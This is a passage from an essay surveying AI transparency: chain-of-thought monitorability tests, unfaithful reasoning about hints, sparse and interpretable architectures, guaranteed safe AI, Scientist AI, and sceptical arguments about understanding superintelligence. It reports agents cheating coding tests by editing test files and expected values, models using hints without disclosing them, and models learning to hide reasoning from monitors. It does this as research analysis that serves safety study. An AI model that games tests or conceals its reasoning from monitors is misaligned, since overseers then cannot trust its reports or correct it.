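Intervention tests need a further correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If it chooses the hinted answer, B, in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, the hint must account for at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the B answers in the hinted runs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of B answers that the monitor flags by this minimum and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 60% of them would therefore score 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8, even if some of the answers it flagged were not caused by the hint.

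The results come from models such as GPT-5 Thinking and o3, which newer models have surpassed. In almost every setting, a monitor did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final answers. The monitor did poorly on one test of whether models change their judgments to please the user. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so an operator can often improve monitoring, with little loss of capability, by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

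The result most relevant to superintelligence is that weak monitors of strong models made better predictions when given more time to reason. Their predictions improved faster when they could read the stronger model's reasoning. OpenAI also found no material loss of monitorability over two large training runs, though its later GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models.

Follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done something "sketchy", also helped. The model's reasoning before its reply was more useful to the monitor than the reply itself. In Ghosh's experiments, by contrast, Claude models' final reports disclosed cheats that their working text never mentioned, so operators may need to try both kinds of text on each model.

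In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the tests (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), including a filter that removes questions on which the hint has too little measurable effect. Outside researchers who ran hint tests on three small DeepSeek models found that the filter removed most of the questions. In one collection of 500 mathematics problems, 3–5% remained on average. The remaining problems differed from model to model, which makes the models' scores hard to compare.

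The same critics rebuilt coding tasks that were meant to be impossible to pass without cheating. These tasks set a length limit by dividing the length of a reference solution by some factor. In one case, the reference had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program of 93. In another, the limit was 20 characters, and the model treated it as a mistake and changed it to 2,000 in the test file. The scoring counts both as cheating. When the critics counted only clear cheats, the monitor's g-mean rose by about 17 percentage points on the tasks with length limits, so the original scoring had made the monitor look worse than it was. The critics value the collection, but they argue that only outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor catches harmful acts, while the others measure how well a model explains itself.

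Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler check in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. They recommend this check for tracking changes during development, not for testing a model that may be trying to evade a monitor.

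### Hints that models use without mentioning

The main objection to this view is that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic made the objection prominent in 2025, using models that are now old. They gave models questions with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning often did not mention the hint.

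Other experiments from that period had similar results. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents models that justified biased answers without disclosing the bias, on ordinary prompts with no planted hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. For an agent under pressure to finish, a shortcut that makes the tests pass seems more like a helpful hint, so the agent may not mention it in its reasoning.

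Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined a sample of papers that use chains of thought and found that 16 of the 42 on medical AI presented those chains as a way to interpret the model.

Defenders of monitoring reply that some of this unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. They add that a monitor can often work with an incomplete account. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert endorsed a wrong option, the model changed its answer on 112 of 398 questions, and a monitor easily detected the change.

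Proponents of this view also point out that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything, so its text may be a justification added afterwards. But if using the hint takes a long calculation, the model has to do the calculation in the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this pattern in Gemini models in 2025, and METR found similar results in experiments with complicated hints.

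Dhoot and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly, each with a hint towards a wrong option. The simple hint stated that option in a tag. Their example of a complex hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (D × V + X) mod 4, the remainder after division by 4. Since D = 3, V = 21 and X = 23, the total is 86 and the remainder is 2, so the hinted option is C.

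With simple hints, the models chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint more often than they chose that option with no hint. The gap ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to almost nothing for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. Part of the drop may only mean that models failed to decode the complex hints, because the experiment can't distinguish that from decoding a hint and not using it.

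The same experiments show that a problem hard for one model may not be hard for another. Most of the eleven models needed to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. Writing raised its accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, compared with 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5. An operator therefore cannot assume that a calculation one model had to write out will appear in another model's text. The models usually showed their work even when they did not need to, and for every type of calculated hint, each model used the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this openness seems to be a habit, which training against a monitor could remove.

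The protection that written reasoning gives therefore depends on whether dangerous acts are hard for the model. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst acts would be hard because they require planning and avoiding detection, as when a model secretly copies itself to another computer. But they leave the question open, since an agent with enough authority could do serious harm with one simple command. Changing an expected value in a test file is also easy, and most current agents could probably do it without writing down why.

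## The view that transparent systems have to be built that way

Interpretability researchers and those who monitor written reasoning both start with a finished network that nobody designed to be readable. Other researchers expect any explanation added afterwards to leave something out, so they want developers to choose designs that make a system's reasons visible from the start.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

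The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to fitting a second, simpler model to a black box to explain it. She argues that if the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

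An explanation can also predict a system's outputs correctly while misdescribing how the system produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could produce similar scores without using race.

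Rudin would replace such systems with models simple enough to be their own explanation. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

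(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, another rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team found faults in the data because they could interpret the results, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly. Building interpretable models takes experts' time and involves some very hard optimisation problems.

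Most of her evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A coding agent works with raw text, which nobody can reduce to a short list of meaningful columns. Her criticism of explanations still applies to attribution graphs, which describe a replacement model rather than the original network. Anthropic's experiments on the original network partly answer that criticism, but only for the parts that a graph captured.

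### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build a language model whose inner workings people could understand, by allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A network with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, so it tends to store concepts separately.

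The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall prediction error.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

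1. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark, and copies the second number to the current position.
3. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model writes.

With everything else frozen, the circuit still did the task. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model's performance collapsed.

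The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure they had not yet seen. This circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

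Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. If the total size stays fixed, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the whole network larger improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of three circuits, picked because they looked simple, also took about a day of a researcher's time. The researchers do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope either to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for the same mechanisms in larger systems, or to train a sparse model that mirrors a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception.

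A circuit explains one task, and the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on text of every kind that the model had trained on. They removed a weight, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo the damage, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should undo none. If "recovery" and "inverse" are the shares of the damage undone in those two cases, then

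score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A rule with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 scores 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model. In a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, 1.5% passed.

Sparsity helps, but most of the remaining weights have no short description, even in models this small. If the 15% held for a network with a billion nonzero weights, an operator would have 150 million descriptions to read. At one per second without a break, that would take almost five years. The operator would need another program to read and summarise them, and would then depend on the kind of explanation Rudin warns about.

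### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any choice of architecture can solve this problem. A capable system has to know an enormous number of ordinary facts, such as that tyres are usually black. People could type them all in, as the long-running Cyc project set out to do, but that is extremely laborious, if it is possible at all. Otherwise a learning algorithm has to find them, and it will store them as unlabelled patterns that refer to other unlabelled patterns. The system's behaviour depends on this knowledge, so Byrnes doesn't see how the system could be inherently transparent to its operators.

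His objection covers every learning algorithm, including those without neural networks. He accepts that a system built on learned knowledge could still be more explainable than current AI, much as people can partly explain their decisions without knowing what their neurons did. He also thinks the work would be easier if people and machines tend to form the same basic concepts. The sparse networks fit his description well, because the researchers chose how many connections to allow but still had to work out afterwards what each one meant.

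### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, avoid part of this difficulty by letting the network itself stay opaque. They would surround it with three other components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

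Each component can be more or less rigorous. The weakest world model on their scale is a trained black-box simulator, and a much stronger one is a set of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

One of their examples is translating a program from the language C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to contain no security flaws of certain kinds. The world model sets out the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An opaque language model can then write the code, because the operator relies on the proof. People need not follow the proof either, provided they trust the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. Computers have already checked proofs that people struggle to follow, such as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes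 problem about fluid flow, which mathematicians find nearly incomprehensible according to Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…*

This design tells an operator a good deal about what a system would do in other conditions and almost nothing about why. The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

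(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, if errors are independent and occur at a rate of one in 1,000 steps, the chance of no errors across all the steps is about 37%. For that chance to be 99%, the error rate has to be about one in 100,000.

Such accuracy is hard to reach where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them, though a cautious list could rule out many useful actions by the system. Harm is also hard to define formally, and an approximate definition may no longer match actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

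They address the problem of learned knowledge by proposing that language models write the world model as a program. They expect such programs to be fairly readable, because language models learned from code that people wrote. Developers could also check that each theory keeps its meaning when translated into plain language and back. They also argue that good enough models of the world must be possible despite its complexity, because an AI system able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. This is a fair argument that a machine could have such a model, but it doesn't show that human experts could audit it.

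### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, wants to express an AI system's knowledge in sentences. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, divide agency into what a system is able to do, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. Scientist AI restricts the first two but not intelligence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a user enters a statement and receives the probability that it is true in its context.

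Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how this would work. Developers first rewrite the training data to separate claims from facts. If a coding agent reports that it repaired some code, the data will contain the statement "the agent wrote that it repaired the code". "The agent repaired the code" is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability. This should discourage the system from simply imitating what people or other AI systems tend to write.

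A neural network called the Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can use an Explainer that proposes relevant statements. Suppose the question is whether the code works, and the Explainer proposes "the agent edited the test". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.7. It gives the code a 0.2 chance of working if the statement is true and a 0.9 chance if it is false. The answer should then be

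0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

Training penalises probabilities that don't fit together in this way, so an explanation has to support its answer numerically, which an ordinary chain of thought doesn't have to do. Outside the Predictor, code that people can audit uses the predictions as a guardrail. The code withholds an output if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too far above the risk from giving no answer.

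The designers acknowledge that the transparency is only partial. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the system's theories should be readable, because training favours compact ones, but that its quick, intuitive answers would generally remain uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but can't explain a snap judgment about where it will go. A user could keep asking for more detail. Their 2026 paper adds that the network might contain beliefs that no statement expresses, and that the problem of drawing these out is not fully solved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if developers reward only true answers in training, the resulting agent may be dishonest in situations unlike those it trained on.

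Bengio and colleagues reply that they don't need to find every hidden belief. To cause serious harm, a hidden aim would have to show up in the explanations or produce many coordinated errors in the risk estimates. They turn this into a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be grouped by their training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument that *C* should be small is that training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. However, the case for small values of *R* and *C* rests on theory, and the bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent that someone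 builds on top of the Predictor.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) presents this work as a formal safety case. It lists requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished method for doing so. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with the guardrail as the first application. Bengio and colleagues expect extra computing power to make the system safer and more accurate, but approximating the ideal probabilities closely might take a very large amount of it. LawZero doesn't yet have a system to test, so nobody can say whether it would perform as well as ordinary models.

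### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that deep learning is opaque and may remain so, but he questions whether superintelligence has to be a single agent. In his alternative, many services each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and some of them develop new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could. An operator would know each service's purpose, the information and resources it receives, and what it produces, without knowing how it computes the result. Drexler calls this functional transparency.

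A developer could divide the work of the agent that edited a test among three services, with one writing code, another running the tests, and a third comparing the code with the task description. If the coding service has no access to the test files, it can't change the expected value. It could still cheat as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's experiments, by adding a special case to its own code, because the operator allows it to write code. Only the service that compares the code with the description could catch this, and the operator would need some reason to trust that service.

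Drexler argues that the division need not sacrifice efficiency or generality. But it creates many more connections that somebody has to oversee. Among 1,000 services, 499,500 pairs could exchange information. Drexler acknowledges that this structure would reduce but not solve the problem of controlling general agents, and that researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

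### Text between components

A more modest design leaves the networks as they are and requires only that their memory and everything they pass to each other be ordinary text. An agent keeps its notes in files that a person can open, and a coordinating model sends instructions in English. This preserves the limit on unwritten reasoning that supporters of monitoring rely on. Scientist AI is stricter, because its Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan across many questions.

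Most current agents already work in roughly this way, so the rule restricts developers little today. It could hold them back later, because a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries only about 17 bits of information. A list of 8,192 activations, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 131,072 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. Developers who let components exchange activations directly might therefore get faster or more capable systems.

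Agents can also write more readable text than their operators have time to read. If 1,000 agents each write 500 words an hour, they produce half a million words an hour. At 250 words a minute, about 33 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

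## The view that a superintelligent system cannot be made transparent

Extra readers help an operator only if they understand what they read. Sceptics expect that no number of readers, however good their tools, would understand a superintelligent system. Some argue that any explanation a person could follow must leave something out, and others appeal to theorems about what computers can compute. Still others expect the system's intelligence to let it make plans that its operators cannot judge and hide things that they cannot find.

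### Explanations that leave something out

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes two claims about advanced AI. The first, unexplainability, is that certain decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation. Yampolskiy does not extend either claim to all decisions, and he accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays noughts and crosses.

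He illustrates unexplainability with a lender whose neural network uses 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Naming the two most important facts would be understandable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the outcome.

Operators cannot understand a large network by reading a complete account of it. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 31,700 years, and the weights alone would not explain why the network did anything.

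This calculation rules out reading the weights one by one, which nobody proposes, but it doesn't rule out a good summary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who are sceptics themselves, explain why in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who asks how a car's differential works wants an explanation in terms of gears, and even a complete answer in terms of quantum fields would not help.

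A short explanation of a single decision can be exact. Suppose the lender's system adds up points and rejects anyone with a total below zero. A recent default and heavy debts together take off 60 points, and each of the other 98 facts can add at most half a point, or 49 points in all. The total will be below zero whatever the rest of the form contains, so naming only the default and the debts gives the applicant a complete reason. Another applicant might be rejected because all 100 facts counted slightly against them, and then no short explanation would be exact.

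Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a model and its decision correspond to a string that nobody can shorten, an exact explanation has to be as long as the model. The counting is correct, but it applies to strings in general, most of which are random. A trained network predicts text by using patterns in the text it learned from, so it is not random, and the counting argument doesn't establish how much those patterns would shorten an explanation of it. Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that its decisions would be worse, but an operator might accept worse decisions in order to have them explained.

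Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the trade-off into a theorem. Rao treats an explanation as a second program that predicts the outputs of the first, and measures the complexity *K* of each by the length of the shortest program that would do the same job. If

K(explanation) < K(model)

then the explanation is wrong about at least one input. The proof is short. An explanation that was right about every input would compute exactly what the model computes, so the two would have the same complexity.

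A description of an AI system that is wrong on very few inputs may still omit what the operator most needs to know. Suppose an agent behaves honestly except when a certain phrase appears in its instructions, which happens in one task out of a million. The description "the agent behaves honestly" is then right 99.9999% of the time, but it leaves out the phrase that triggers dishonesty. Rao therefore separates average error from worst-case error, and an operator can infer little about the worst case from a low average.

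Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for some inputs, such as applicants within a narrow range of incomes. Explaining the output for all inputs quickly gets harder as the number of variables grows. If each variable has ten possible levels and the output follows no pattern except that similar inputs give similar outputs, a table for two variables needs about 100 entries and one for ten variables needs about 10 billion.

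Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility depends less on the length of explanations than on the limits of human ability. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, his shorter version for the website Mind Matters, contrasts the seven or so items a person can hold in short-term memory with the trillion a machine could hold. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. These figures are weak evidence. People use paper, computers and colleagues to get around the limits of their memory, and nobody has shown that any concept requires a particular IQ. He also maps decisions onto mathematical statements, some of which are true but have no proof. But he concedes that the mapping need not preserve what a decision was about, and without that it is hard to see how an unprovable statement is relevant to an unexplained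 loan decision.

His example of a child who asks where babies come from is more persuasive. A parent may answer that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings them. The first answer leaves out nearly everything, but it is true and the child could correctly infer from it that a baby has two parents, whereas the second is a lie. The child can't tell whether it has been given a simplification or a lie, and an operator who gets a simple explanation from a superintelligent system may be in the same position, especially if the system fits its explanation to what the operator will believe.

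The only conclusion that strictly follows from these arguments is that no explanation simpler than a system can predict everything the system would do. Whether a good summary would leave out something dangerous depends on the system and on whether the operator can test the summary.

### What no program can decide

An operator could leave the checking to another program, since a computer can go through a trillion numbers quickly. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer certain questions correctly for every program and input. One such question, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

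Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use it to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their argument in 2021. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that always finishes and always answers correctly whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
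2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. If *T* stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If *T* never stops, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T* and *I*, so the checker cannot exist.

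Rice's theorem extends the result beyond harm to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Examples include whether a program would edit a test file on some input and whether it displays superintelligence. From the second example, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

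The theorem limits what an operator can learn about an agent's behaviour in other conditions. It doesn't prevent anyone from finding out what an agent did yesterday or why, or from settling particular cases. Another example from Alfonseca and colleagues is the busy beaver, the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size for a very simple machine. No general method can identify busy beavers, but people have settled the case of programs with five internal states. The best known of these ran for 47,176,870 steps, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 others were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that none beat it. The work had taken decades, for programs far smaller than anything an operator would want to run. One program with six states runs for more than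 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary programs. An operator doesn't have to use an arbitrary program. Developers could start from components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which would yield an unlimited number of systems known to have that property.

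The halting problem also doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks, because they perform a fixed number of operations on each input and then stop. If the inputs have a limited length, a checker could in principle try them all. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, however, there are about 4 × 10⁵¹⁷ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check in practice.

Turning the network into an agent brings back the theoretical problem, since the loop of actions and results may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a hard limit on the number of steps, such as the 30 turns that Ghosh allowed in the coding experiments. They would also run a judging program on every output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. This replacement works for any system that is certain to stop, but somebody has to write the judging program. A program that checks whether a command changes a test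 file may be easy to write, but harm is as hard to define here as in the safety specifications of guaranteed safe AI.

Rice's theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". An operator can reject every system that gets this answer, along with those that fail. For example, such a checker might approve a coding service only if the service cannot write to the test files. It would reject many harmless services but never approve one that could edit a test.

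Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions are useless for superintelligence. To help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, they argue, a system must take in the state of the world and be able to run any computation. This may be right, but it is a prediction about which systems will be useful, and no theorem supports it. They also concede that people run billions of ordinary programs without proof of safety and are confident enough for practical purposes. The theorem applies equally to payroll software, so any reason to worry more about a superintelligence must come from something other than the theorem.

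### How long an explanation takes to find

A computer may take too long to answer a question that it can answer in principle. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer certain questions about their decisions. The models take yes-or-no facts as input and give a yes-or-no answer.

In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are standard classes of hard problems. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no fast method solves every case of these problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions.

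| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee it, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs that share these facts get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

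The lender's points system is a linear model, so adding up the most that the other facts could contribute was enough to check that the default and the debts guaranteed a rejection. A neural network generally allows no such shortcut. If it uses 100 yes-or-no facts and somebody proposes ten of them as the full reason for a decision, the obvious check is to try every combination of the other 90, which would take about 39 billion years at a billion combinations per second.

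These results partly support Rudin's preference for simple models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, so the decisions of a model that people call interpretable may still be hard to explain. Under a further technical assumption, Barceló and colleagues also show that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is for interpretability researchers to find circuits inside a network. It covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms part of every layer in most language models. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output by itself. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit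 has to work for all inputs. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. No fast method reliably gets close to the smallest circuit, under any of the five definitions of "close" that the researchers tried.

Researchers have repeatedly found circuits that match the network on their examples but fail on others, partly because explaining a network's behavior on one input doesn't explain its behavior on all inputs. Attribution graphs have the same weakness, because each describes only one prompt.

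Adolfi and colleagues describe a circuit that is easier to find than the smallest one. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Researchers can find such a circuit by removing neurons one by one until the output changes. In a network of 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 tests, whereas there are about 10³⁰¹ sets of neurons to consider in a search for the smallest circuit. A circuit found by removal may contain many unnecessary neurons, but an operator seldom needs the smallest one. OpenAI's prediction about missing brackets, for example, would have been just as useful if a smaller circuit had existed.

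These hardness results all concern worst cases, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Programs that solve NP-complete problems often do well on the cases that arise in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to convert some circuit questions into a form that these programs accept. But they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not generally easy to analyze, because current methods often disagree about which circuit is responsible for a behavior. Some researchers are now looking for circuit-finding methods that come with proofs, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Others restrict the network to make it easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), for example, concerns networks that process each input separately and add up the results, which makes them less flexible.

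The worst case matters more if someone is trying to bring it about. A superintelligent system that helped write its own code or design its successor might choose a form that is hard to check. Complexity theory cannot settle whether it would do so, because that depends on the system's aims.

### A system that is cleverer than its operators

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot judge a superintelligent system's plans by reading them. The system would be valuable because it knows things that people don't, and its plans would depend on that knowledge. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design uses physical laws they have never heard of. He thinks that if operators can foresee every effect of a system's plan, the system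 must be much weaker than people in that field.

In some fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a chess player who could never have found a queen sacrifice but can follow the forced checkmate in twelve moves that justifies it. Similarly, a small program can check a proof that no human could have written. Operators could accept only plans that come with this kind of evidence. The approach works best where people can state exactly what counts as success, which they can do in chess and mathematics but not for a plan to reform an economy. An operator may also care less about how a plan works than about whether the system expects it to hurt people, and that expectation might be much easier to detect. Yudkowsky doubts this because he expects the system's concepts to be utterly unlike human ones, which is an empirical question.

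*Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another page on the book's website, answers an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares report hearing from leaders of AI companies. The objection is that a system can't deceive its operators without thinking that deception would be useful, and operators who could read its thoughts would notice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can read those thoughts well enough yet. They add that developers who detected such a thought would be tempted to train the model until the alarm stopped, which might teach it to hide the thought rather than drop it. Baker and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised a model's written reasoning.

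A hypothetical example shows how much the developer's response to a detector matters. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous aim, and that a detector flags 90 of those 100 and none of the others. If the developer discards the flagged models, 910 remain, of which ten (about 1.1%) are dangerous. Suppose the developer instead retrains the flagged models until the detector no longer flags them. If this removes the aim from half of them and only the detectable signs from the other half, 55 of the 1,000 models (5.5%) are dangerous and the detector flags none.

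So a developer who never trains against a detector can still learn a good deal from it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work, made a related point about models' written reasoning when he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that it is very convenient but also very fragile, and that developers must take care not to spoil it. Such restraint is expensive, however, and few companies would willingly discard a finished frontier model. A company that instead keeps changing its training methods until a model passes runs the same risk as one that trains against the detector, only more slowly. The 1.1% figure also holds only if dangerous models escape detection by luck. If every sufficiently capable model could recognise the detector and evade it, discarding the flagged models would remove only the less capable ones.

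Yudkowsky and Soares see a chicken-and-egg problem in using other AI systems to monitor a superintelligent one, since a weak monitor would not understand the system and a strong one would itself be dangerous. This objection is weaker than it looks because a monitor does not need all the abilities of the system it watches. For example, a program that can't play chess well can still check that every move is legal. OpenAI had some success using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, but the stronger models wrote readable reasoning and had no evident intent to mislead. Nobody has tested a monitor on a system that is far more capable than people and is trying to deceive them.

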